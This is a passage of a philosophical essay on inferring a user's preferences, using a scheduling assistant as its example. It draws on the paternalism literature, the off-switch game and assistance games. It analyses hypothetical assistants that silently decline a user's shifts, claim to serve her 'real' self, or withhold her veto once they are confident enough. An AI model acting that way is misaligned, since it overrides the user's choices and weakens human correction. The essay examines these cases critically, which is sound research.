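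A sensible explanation needs more detail, including how strongly pressure affects Ana, on which days, and why this manager affects her more than the last one did. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of people's social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A good account of what those people want would have to include details like this.

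Simplicity also can't separate the sensible explanation of Ana's behaviour from the opposite one, in which all her values are reversed and her planner looks for the worst option instead of the best. Both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, and the program for the second is barely longer.

The results about absurd and reversed explanations hold if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture with mostly informal support. Even without that conjecture, the result about reversed explanations shows that simplicity can't be the only guide, because a system that can't tell what Ana wants from its opposite shouldn't be changing her calendar.

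To infer what someone wants, looking at how she decides would help more than watching what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want him to win so that he will like her. If she stayed in because of her own cards, she wants the money. If she stayed in because Bob's confident manner convinced her that he probably had the better hand, she wants him to win.

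Alice makes the same move in both cases, but someone who could see her calculation would know which Alice it was. This works only if the observer knows what the steps in her reasoning represent, and nobody can yet read Ana's reasoning about overtime that way.

The system needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. It can't get this premise from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this makes the task hopeless. People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share many such premises. A friend who tells Ana "you only said yes because he was standing there" is relying on one. Setting b to either 2 or 0 is also a normative assumption, since 0 treats everything that influences Ana's choice as something she wants.

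### Models of people who contradict themselves

Researchers have built models with more realistic psychology than a single bias term. Evans and colleagues model people who overvalue immediate rewards by dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

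Evans and colleagues use the test case of a walker choosing where to eat. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. A naive walker sets off for the café that way, reaches the donuts and goes in, while a sophisticated one expects this and takes a longer route. The model was given three trips by one walker, who ate donuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the walker prefers donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is compatible with an even split, so it shows that people don't just count meals, but it is weak evidence that the café is the right answer.

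The model infers that the walker prefers the café because it treats her undiscounted values as her preferences and the pull of nearby donuts as interference. This is a common view, but someone who sees good reason to have a donut now could reject it. Evans and colleagues used human judgments as their standard and called finding an alternative a priority for further work.

In Ana's case, it isn't clear which option corresponds to the donut. Dinner is tonight and the overtime pay arrives at the end of the month, so perhaps her two evenings off were the lapses and she wants the money even more than her choices suggest. Or perhaps the overtime was the lapse, because it brought the immediate relief of not having to refuse her manager, and the lonely evening came later. The designer has to choose one of these explanations before the model can infer what she wants.

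In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study the same problem on online platforms. They start with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post or video, the considered self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self gets hooked with probability p, and then the user carries on regardless. Each item is worth v to the considered self while it is interested, and each costs W in time the user could have spent elsewhere. On average:

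items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the considered self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Some invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1, show what can go wrong.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

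A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two middle rows, although one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions keep growing until the benefit falls below zero and the user quits. This can happen even when the platform's goal is to make its users happy, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout.

Platforms can get more evidence by running surveys, or by inserting breaks and seeing who leaves. But Kleinberg and colleagues say that conclusions from such design changes depend on a designer's intuition about what the change does, and "cannot be inferred from data alone". They also acknowledge choosing to treat the considered self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. That choice is plausible for crisps. But Ana might still want both the shifts and the dinners after thinking it over, and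 a model with one impulsive self and one considered self would have to wrongly treat one of those wants as impulsive.

Inverse reinforcement learning also usually assumes that a person is already fairly good at getting what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and models someone whose choices improve with practice. It proves guarantees for some inference methods in this setting and shows that guarantees are impossible in other cases. This model describes Ana better if she is new to overtime. But its learner gets better at pursuing one underlying reward, whereas Dewey's inquirer may come to want something else. If Ana gives up on the deposit next spring, such a system could easily infer that she had wanted free evenings all along and that this winter's shifts were clumsy attempts to get them.

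### Do Ana's notes settle it?

The regret in Ana's notes looks like the missing evidence, because she seems to identify her own mistakes there. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that platforms could ask people how long they want to spend online and compare the answers with how long they do spend. They also warn against simply minimising regret. People who never open the app have nothing to regret, just as Ana could stop regretting missed dinners by losing touch with her friends. The content that serves users best may also still cause some regret.

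Writing notes is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. To use the notes, the assistant needs an account of when Ana writes them. Maybe she writes at eleven at night, after a shift, with photos of the dinner on her phone, and never on payday. If so, the assistant also needs a bias term for the notes. Asking her outright doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty, because even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out.

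The notes are still some evidence of what Ana values. Most people would accept the reasonable assumption that what they write at leisure reflects their values better than what they tap under pressure. Ana might not, if she uses her notes to complain.

### Purified preferences

Economists have had the same argument for years. They traditionally measured how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer, and inferred those preferences from people's choices. This works badly if choices depend on irrelevant details. In one experiment, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12.

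Many behavioural economists respond with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman called *preference purification*. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have preferred without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control, and judge her welfare by those reconstructed preferences. Subtracting 2 from Ana's log-odds is a crude version of this method.

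Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists proceed as if everyone had such an agent, with consistent preferences underneath the errors, though they don't literally believe in it. It seems irrational for the wording to double the price of the mugs, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

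Infante and colleagues do accept some corrections. If two energy companies sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake, because the cheaper one is better whatever she feels about them. Ana's misreading of her overtime rate is similar, but mugs and dinners can't be ranked independently of how people feel about them.

They also think purification lacks support from psychology. A cafeteria customer takes the cake when it is at the front because he pays more attention to it there. Calling some other pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to that explanation. Purifiers define errors as departures from correct reasoning, but they don't describe that reasoning or show that it would produce a single ranking. If it wouldn't, there may be no hidden preference to find.

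Hausman replied that we can identify what someone really prefers without assuming an inner agent. His example was Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on how they are displayed. Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, so Hausman concluded that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Joe can affirm or dispute this account.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that regret depends on context too. Suppose Joe also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had reached the counter hungry with only enough money for fruit, he might have regretted not bringing more. Asking Joe which preference is truly his doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

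This is a good objection to using regret to detect hidden preferences, and it applies directly to Ana's notes. It is weaker against Hausman's remark that Joe can affirm or dispute the account, because Joe may be making up his mind rather than reporting a preference he already had. Making up one's mind is roughly what Dewey thought appraisal was. In that case, the assistant can't find Ana's appraised want in her records because she hasn't formed it yet.

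The debate is still open. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). This defence doesn't need to assume an inner agent. But attitudes can usually be made to fit in more than one way. Ana could work fewer shifts or stop minding about the dinners, and someone would have to choose between these.

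### Inferring motives from screenshots

An assistant built on a language model may have no identifiable bias term. Its normative assumptions are spread through its training and instructions. Such assumptions are easier to see in a system whose designers describe each step, such as Dawn, the agent that Zhao and colleagues built to infer people's motives from their computer use.

One language model turns the screenshots into factual observations. Another groups the observations from each day and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. It then does the same with insights from different days, to find motives that last. Its instructions are to group items that conflict or that form a recurring pattern. One observation can support several insights, and its meaning depends on the observations grouped with it. For example, juggling administrative tasks suggests overcommitment when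 grouped with volunteering for extra work, but procrastination when grouped with leaving important work undone.

Nine people tested the insights by giving 174 ratings of statements about themselves. Some statements came from this method and others from an earlier one that mostly reports facts and preferences. On a scale from −3 to 3, the insights scored much higher for revealing something important about who the person was (1.17 against −0.37), but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with nine people this is weak evidence that the insights are as accurate as the earlier method's statements.

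Some participants were delighted, and one said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. Another found some insights "dramatized". The system also wrongly took one woman's social media browsing and personal appointments as signs of pressure at work. Participants' agreement is an imperfect test of accuracy, because people readily recognise themselves in personality descriptions that would fit almost anyone. It would help to know how participants rated insights about a stranger.

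In the separate trial of Dawn's proposals, participants gave 140 ratings across 35 tasks. They said Dawn's proposals addressed their underlying needs "very much" or "extremely" twice as often as the comparison agent's did. For one user's report on AI and social media, the comparison agent offered an outline. Dawn had inferred that the user switched between platforms to cope with difficult work, so it offered to split the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. That may be what she needed, but the offer treats the switching as a problem to manage, and no screenshot could show that it was one.

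A model told to look for tension will tend to find some. It then still has to decide which side is the problem, as it did when it judged one participant's cooking harmful to his research.

### Who has made the appraisal?

A designer who sets b to 2 has decided that pressure from Ana's manager is not one of her reasons for working. But Ana would have to consider whether that pressure is a reason, and how good a one, to appraise the shifts herself. The designer has decided this without knowing her contract, savings or friends, and has probably done so for every other user as well. So the deciding judgment is the designer's, although it falls well short of an appraisal in Dewey's sense because nobody has tested it in Ana's life.

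Armstrong and Mindermann observe that any division of behaviour into wants and errors carries information about whoever made it, including their culture and personality. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Estimating b from other people's judgments would replace the designer's view with theirs. Leaving b to a language model brings in the views of the people who trained and instructed the model.

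Ana could supply the premise herself. The assistant might tell her that she accepts far more shifts when her manager is watching, and ask whether she wants it to discount those acceptances. The designer would still choose what to ask about, but Ana would decide whether the pressure is a reason to discount them, and she could change her answer after trying it for a month.

If nobody asks Ana, the designer's premise can go uncorrected. When she complains that she wants the shifts back, an assistant with b fixed at 2 can treat the complaint as one more thing she said under pressure. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system which maximises an inferred reward, and regards the person as irrational, can do better by its own measure by taking control of the person's behaviour. They add that their mathematics does not yet capture "self-determination".

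## When does correcting a want become paternalism?

People correct each other's wants all the time, and few people mind when a friend says "you'll hate that flat". But an assistant that attributes Ana's complaint to pressure from her manager has stopped taking her word about her own life, which sounds objectionable. Philosophers discuss where to draw the line in work on paternalism, mostly about governments, doctors and parents.

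### Dworkin's three conditions

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. On his account, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

1. the act interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. Y has not consented to it, and
3. X's only reason is a belief that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

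If the assistant accepts the shifts, it doesn't interfere with Ana's choice, even if it mentions the dinners first, no matter how much that annoys her. But Dworkin counts lying and withholding information a person has a right to as clear cases of interference. So an assistant that leaves some shifts off Ana's list for her own good interferes with her choice, even though she can take any shift the list shows.

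Asking Ana before accepting a shift usually doesn't interfere with anything either, since she can quickly say yes. If she loses the shift because of the wait, asking does interfere, but it is paternalistic only if the assistant asked for her own good. If it asked because it wasn't sure whether "every" covered Sundays, it was clumsily trying to follow her instruction. An override therefore needn't be paternalistic. It can even be worse than paternalism without being paternalistic, as it would be if the assistant declined shifts so that Ana would spend her evenings on its maker's other apps.

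Silently declining shifts for Ana's own good meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. She hasn't objected, but Dworkin requires only that she hasn't consented.

Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to pin down. He imagines a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves money to her sibling instead, with instructions to spend it in her interests. This doesn't obviously interfere with her liberty, because she had no claim to the money. Ana's case differs, even though a developer might say that nobody owes her an accepted shift either. She gave the assistant access to the board to carry out her instructions, and she is relying on it. If it openly refused to handle overtime, she could accept the shifts herself.

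The condition about X's reason still makes sense for a scheduling assistant, though it may seem odd to ask what the assistant believes. One can look instead at its instructions, or at why its developers made it decline shifts.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term *soft paternalism* for the view that others may interfere with a person's choice only when it isn't fully voluntary. He thought they may inform her or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but must respect the voluntary choice she then makes. A *hard paternalist* thinks interference is sometimes justified even when the choice is voluntary and informed.

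Ana often accepts shifts when she is tired and her manager can see her answer. A soft paternalist might let the assistant hold offers overnight and ask her in the morning. If she still wants every shift, the assistant has to accept them.

It is hard to decide how voluntary a choice has to be. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) uses the phrase "substantially voluntary", which is open to interpretation, since most choices involve some pressure. A designer who fixes the bias term for Ana's manager at 2 has in effect decided that many of her acceptances weren't voluntary. If nothing she says later can change that decision, this is hard paternalism, even if it is called something softer.

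Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with means from interfering with ends. If a man is about to jump out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground, someone who interferes only with means would stop him, because he has the facts wrong. The same person would have to let him jump if he were doing it because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Ana's misreading of her overtime rate is a factual mistake, like the belief about floating, but her caring more about a deposit than about dinners is a matter of ends.

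There is a case for hard paternalism. People know that they give too little weight to future harm, so they might all reasonably agree to a law that forces them to wear seat belts. But the benefits of overriding someone's choice are harder to measure if running one's own life is part of what makes it go well. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that a person's way of arranging his existence is best "because it is his own mode". If he was right, counting Ana's dinners isn't enough to show that she is better off.

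### Can a question be paternalistic?

In his 2011 book *Liberalism without Perfection*, Jonathan Quong argues instead that the core of paternalism is a negative judgment about someone's ability to advance her own interests, whether or not the act restricts her liberty. Sládeček, discussing Quong, describes a parent who could get a child to eat healthy food by force, by offering rewards or by keeping no junk food in the house. These methods restrict the child to different degrees, but each is paternalistic if the parent uses it because he or she doesn't trust the child to decide.

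On this view, even a question can be paternalistic. Two assistants might each ask Ana, "Do you still want every shift?" One asks everybody this before filling more than five evenings, because plans change. The other asks because its memory describes her as bad at decisions. Only the second is paternalistic, although Ana sees the same words from both. Cahyono's tests suggest that an assistant can acquire such a description from one passing remark.

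Telling Ana what overtime pays needn't involve any such judgment, because perfectly competent people can lack a fact.

An obvious objection is that some negative judgments are true. If Ana is bad at predicting how tired she will be, it isn't clear why acting on that judgment is wrong just because it is unflattering. Quong answers that treating an adult as unable to pursue her own good demeans her. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, replies that this account makes impossible demands on people if paternalism is presumptively wrong and everyone has a duty to reduce wrongness. Negative judgments are certainly hard to stop making, for example when a friend is bad with money.

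Quong's account explains why a polite question can insult Ana. But she can still take the shift after being asked an insulting question. Even an assistant with the highest opinion of her judgment might decline Thursday's shift for her because it thinks it has noticed something she hasn't. Whether she keeps control of the decision therefore has to be checked separately from what the assistant thinks of her.

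### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, think mild paternalism is often welcome. Their 2008 book *Nudge* recommends changing how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. The aim is to make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares this to a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to her. He calls it paternalism of means, not ends. One of his examples is Luke, who wants to take his heart medication but keeps forgetting, and is very glad when his doctor sends text reminders. Another is Edna, a professor who has long meant to join her university's pension plan and is relieved when the university enrols her automatically.

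The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, objects that if a GPS is paternalistic, so are chefs and car mechanics, and the word loses any useful meaning. He has a point, since people who hire experts have usually asked for their help. Whether or not a GPS counts as paternalistic, Ana's assistant works like one when it finds three Sunday shifts that pay as much as six weeknights, but when it decides that she should want the dinners, it is more like a GPS that changes the destination she entered.

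"As judged by themselves" is a clear standard when a person's judgments agree over time, but Ana's may not. On Sunday she may want the shifts, on Thursday night she may regret them, and in June she may be glad she took them. Each is her own judgment, so the standard doesn't determine which one should count.

Sunstein acknowledges the problem and illustrates it with Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure about a risky operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, Thomas agrees and is happy with his decision. He is just as happy to decline if the doctor advises against the operation and stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein concludes that the doctor has to consider directly what is good for Thomas, or find out what informed people typically choose for themselves. He adds that the standard still rules some things out, such as a nudge that people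 dislike afterwards.

Sugden doubts that Thomas's judgment will stay the same. Just before surgery, Thomas might read a website that presents the operation the other way and wish he had refused it. Anyone applying the standard then has to choose between two judgments by the same man, and asking him again won't help, just as it didn't with Joe and his cake.

The same problem would let an assistant justify almost anything Ana gets used to. She may come to like her free evenings if it declines her shifts for two months, or the money if it accepts them, and so she may approve either way. Sunstein is uneasy about this too, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

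Ana's approval beforehand is better evidence in one respect, because the correction can't have produced it. But earlier judgments can be badly informed. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind. Jonathan now can't imagine why anyone would do it.

### Berlin and the "real" self

Sunstein openly calls himself a paternalist. The political theorist Isaiah Berlin worried about people who override others and deny doing so. His *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of interference by other people, from positive liberty, being one's own master.

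He thought that people had twisted the idea of self-mastery into an excuse for oppression, often through poor logic. Someone who controls an impulse can seem to have two selves, one that rules and one that obeys. Others are then tempted to call the ruling self the "real" one and to claim they know what it wants better than the person does.

An assistant might say that free evenings would be good for Ana even though she can't see it. Berlin accepts that such a claim can be true, and that coercing someone for their own good may occasionally benefit them and even enlarge their liberty. The assistant might add that Ana would agree if she were wiser. For Berlin, this means at most that a wiser Ana wouldn't resist.

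He condemns the further claim that Ana already wills the free evenings through a "real" self she may know nothing about, and that declining her shifts therefore isn't coercion. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

Berlin's argument doesn't condemn every override. If the assistant tells Ana that it went against her instruction because it thinks the shifts are bad for her, it admits to overruling her, and she can demand a justification. But if it claims to have done what she really wanted, she has no grounds for complaint, and any protest can be dismissed as her lower self speaking. Berlin was thinking of tyrannies, and a lost shift is trivial by comparison, but the reasoning is equally bad in both cases.

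An assistant can infer what Ana wants without impersonating her. It can guess that she would rather have her evenings free, and she may say that it guessed right. The guess becomes impersonation once her denial no longer counts against it. Proposals to serve what people *would* want if they were better informed avoid this particular charge as long as they don't equate that with what people actually want.

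### Cases that favour intervention

Mill's best-known example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. In Dworkin's version, he speaks only Japanese, so a bystander can't warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. The bystander is relying on the man's own appraisal, or at least on a safe guess about it, since hardly anyone crossing a bridge wants to fall. Once the man understands the danger, the bystander no longer needs to guess. If he still wants to cross, a soft paternalist has to let him, even if he means to kill himself. A hard paternalist might still stop him.

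An assistant is rarely in this position, because it can message Ana. But suppose she is asleep, an offer expires in ten minutes, and the shift falls on the day of her sister's wedding. She probably forgot about the wedding when she said "every". If her employer lets people withdraw, the assistant should accept the shift and point out the clash, which leaves both options open until she wakes. If acceptance is binding, it has to guess what she would say on waking, rather than decide for itself how much weddings matter.

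Other people are temporarily unable to appraise anything, perhaps because they are delirious or severely depressed, so a doctor or relative has to do it for them. Dworkin sets out one argument for allowing this. Because anyone can become depressed, everyone would agree to short interventions that prevent suicide, to find out whether the person is depressed and try to treat it. This agreement is hypothetical, so each intervention still rests on someone else's appraisal, which should last only as long as the incapacity.

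An AI system may permanently label a user as incapable when her incapacity is only temporary. In *Situating Vulnerability*, a paper about chatbots that people treat as companions, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that classing users as vulnerable "licenses paternalism", because the label justifies overriding what a user says she needs. They want systems to respond to situations instead, such as a decision made under pressure, and to drop the assessment when the situation ends. They would still take group membership into account, particularly with minors, because some risks to minors never show up in the conversation. So if Ana has been awake for twenty hours, her assistant may have reason to wait until morning, but not to record that she can't manage her time. The assistant is also a poor judge of incapacity if it acts on its own findings unchecked.

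Addiction is different, because the person may have already made the appraisal. Sunstein's example is Ted, who smokes, wishes he had never started, and can't quit until graphic pictures on the packets upset him so much that he stops. Although nobody was forcing Ted to smoke, he lacked positive liberty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates with someone who fails to control a passion she would rather be rid of. Ted's own judgment justifies the help, because he disapproved of his smoking before anyone intervened.

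An outsider can't safely infer such a judgment from behaviour. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) imagines Jane, who resolves to avoid cake but often eats it anyway. She might explain this same behaviour by saying that she can't resist cake, which would be a judgment against eating it, or by saying that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions.

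When Sunstein asked roughly 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70% said yes. Sugden replied that the question set a very low threshold for a yes, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. Admitting to a weakness also doesn't amount to asking someone to deal with it. Unless Ana has described her overtime as something she can't resist, her assistant has no grounds for treating it as an addiction.

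Sugden thought it would be more revealing to see how many people choose to restrict themselves. Some gambling sites have a "panic button" that lets customers lock themselves out for a fixed period. At one British firm with 2.7 million online users, customers used it to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users.

Suppose that in January Ana tells her assistant to refuse more than two shifts a week, even if she begs, and in March she begs. Her own earlier appraisal permits the assistant to refuse. Refusing isn't impersonation, because she consciously chose the limit and consented in advance to the assistant's enforcing it. But she objects now, and she may have learned something new since January, such as that her rent is going up. Dewey thought every appraisal should stay open to revision, so the limit shouldn't shut out new reasons. Ana could set a 48-hour delay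 on any change to the limit. If she only wanted to avoid an awkward conversation with her manager, that pressure would pass during the delay, but a rent increase would still be a reason to change the limit afterward.

A commitment that can't be undone is harder to defend. Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, and Dworkin reads his argument as protecting their future autonomy. By the same reasoning, if Ana gets sick of planning her evenings, she is entitled to hand the job over completely, provided she can take it back.

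### A current proposal to support flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as follow instructions and avoid harm. It points out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, so satisfying their preferences can leave them worse off. It suggests that a system's memory could give users' long-term projects priority over impulsive requests, and that future models might, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals.

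Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They also think that people who want a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

This is a sensible distinction, but general consent doesn't settle particular cases. Ana might authorise an assistant to help her live a better life without having decided whether that life includes Thursday's shift. The assistant has to classify her requests in its memory to put her long-term projects ahead of her impulses, and "accept every shift" could be an impulse or part of a plan to buy a flat. If she can't see or change the classification, the assistant has made that judgment for her.

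Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a user's shift from impulsive to reflective desires could be an early sign of flourishing. But if developers train a system to produce this shift, it may learn to talk people out of their first requests, including the good ones.

The group leaves open the harder question of when a system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of "implied or longer-term flourishing." If a goal is only implied, someone has to decide that it is Ana's.

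### A test for corrections

Four questions can help decide whether a correction leaves the appraisal with the person:

1. Does the system disclose the correction?
2. Does it give its reasons?
3. Can the person refuse before the correction takes effect?
4. If they still disagree, who prevails?

The system should disclose its purpose as well as what it does. Dworkin notes that customers in a cafeteria can see the fruit at eye level without realising that someone put it there to change what they eat. Ana could be in the same position if her assistant always listed the free evening above the shift. Dworkin also cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default kept its effect even when people learned why it was there, which is some evidence against the worry that disclosure stops a nudge from working.

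Ana also needs reasons she can dispute. She can't easily dispute "you'd be happier", but if the assistant says she wrote about missing her friends on three evenings last week, she can reply that she was tired and would do the same again.

Ana has to get a chance to refuse before the shift expires, and refusing has to be easy. She doesn't really have that chance if the assistant asks again every evening until she gives in. The assistant should also treat her refusal as evidence about what she wants.

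An assistant could do well on the first three questions and still overrule Ana. It could explain why it plans to decline Thursday's shift, hear her objection, and decline the shift anyway. When a choice mainly affects her own life, Ana's decision should stand unless she can't yet understand the danger, is temporarily incapable of deciding, or has set a limit that is still in effect. If she drives a bus and would be working without sleep, the assistant may have reason to refuse the shift to protect her passengers, which isn't paternalism. If she never answers the assistant's question about her evenings, it should follow her last clear instruction and accept the shift.

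## Does uncertainty about a person's preferences make a system defer to them?

Developers could give Ana's assistant a rule that her decision stands, but people who write rules can't foresee every case. Some researchers have therefore looked for a design in which deferring helps the system achieve its goal. If a system's only goal is to get Ana what she wants, and it isn't sure what that is, it should do better by asking her and accepting the answer.

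### Assistance games

The best-known design of this kind is the *assistance game*. A person and a machine share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a range of guesses about them and narrows these down by watching her. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley developed the idea. The centre's founder, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explained it to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

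Assistance games were originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, according to a CHAI progress report (2020). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats Ana as if she didn't know that anyone was learning from her. In an assistance game she does know, so she might turn down a shift just to teach the assistant something.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the idea with a robot babysitter told to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the children's mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed goal keeps trying to leave, but a robot in an assistance game takes the barricade as evidence that she doesn't want the children in the park.

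### What a veto is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. They proved that if she always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad for her.

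Suppose the assistant plans to decline Ana's Thursday shift. Score accepting the shift, as she asked, at 0. The assistant gives a probability of 0.6 that declining is worth +4 to her and 0.4 that it is worth −6:

declining without asking = (0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 6) = 0

letting her decide = (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 0) = 2.4

Asking is worth 2.4 more because Ana would stop the plan whenever it was bad. The assistant doesn't need a separate instruction to respect her.

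But Ana can make mistakes. If she answers wrongly with probability e, she blocks some good plans and lets some bad ones through, so asking is worth 2.4 − 4.8e. This is above zero as long as she is right more than half the time.

Now suppose the assistant reads a year of her notes and becomes 95% confident that declining is worth +4. Declining without asking is then worth 3.5, and asking is worth 3.8 − 4.1e. It should ask only if she is wrong less than about 7% of the time.

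| Confidence that the plan is good | Declining without asking | Asking Ana | Asking is better if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 2.4 − 4.8e | 50% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 3.2 − 4.4e | 27% |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 3.8 − 4.1e | 7% |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 3.96 − 4.02e | 1.5% |

Ana is equally reliable in every row. Only the assistant's confidence in its plan changes, and this affects how much weight her veto carries, because the assistant treats the veto as evidence about whether the plan is good. If she errs one time in ten and the assistant starts at 0.60 confidence, her "no" would cut the probability that the plan is good to 0.14, and the assistant would drop the plan. If it starts at 0.95, her "no" would cut the probability only to 0.68. Declining the shift would still be worth about +0.8, so the assistant does better by never giving her the chance to stop it.

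The assistant can't read her error rate off her vetoes either, so its estimate of that rate needs a normative assumption too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve:

incentive to wait = (σ² × s) − (|μ| × c)

Here μ is the robot's best guess at the plan's value, and σ² measures how unsure the robot is about that value. The term s is how much more likely the person is to approve as the plan gets better, and c is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. If her answers don't depend on how good the plan is, s is zero and waiting for her answer can only lose value.

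Their example of a person who shouldn't get a veto is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. But in this model, the toddler and Ana differ only in how often they err and how sure the machine is. A confident enough assistant would therefore take the switch away from Ana too, even though she is an adult deciding how to spend her own Thursday.

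Ana's veto would keep some value even if the assistant knew her preferences exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person may know facts that the machine lacks. Ana might know, for example, that Thursday's dinner has been cancelled. That gives the assistant a reason to ask her for information, but providing information is a much smaller role than making the final decision.

Designers could keep the assistant permanently unsure so that it always asks, but it would then be less useful to her, because it would ignore good evidence and delay good plans. In simulations, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from, and an assistant that manages a whole calendar has many.

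### Obedience against inference

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a series of decisions in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). At each step, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot either follows it or does what it thinks she would prefer. She usually orders good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot learns her preferences from all her orders, including the mistaken ones.

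A robot that makes the best use of a person's orders as evidence of her preferences never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. It has to disobey sometimes to gain this advantage. It obeys less over time, and in the long run it follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway. The more mistakes the person makes, the more she eventually gains from the robot's disobedience, though the robot takes longer to learn from her orders.

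This is a real argument for correcting people. If Ana accepts a shift at midnight that she meant to turn down, a purely obedient assistant books the shift anyway. But the result assumes that the robot has the right kind of model of her, and Milli and colleagues thought it almost certain that real models of human preferences would be wrong.

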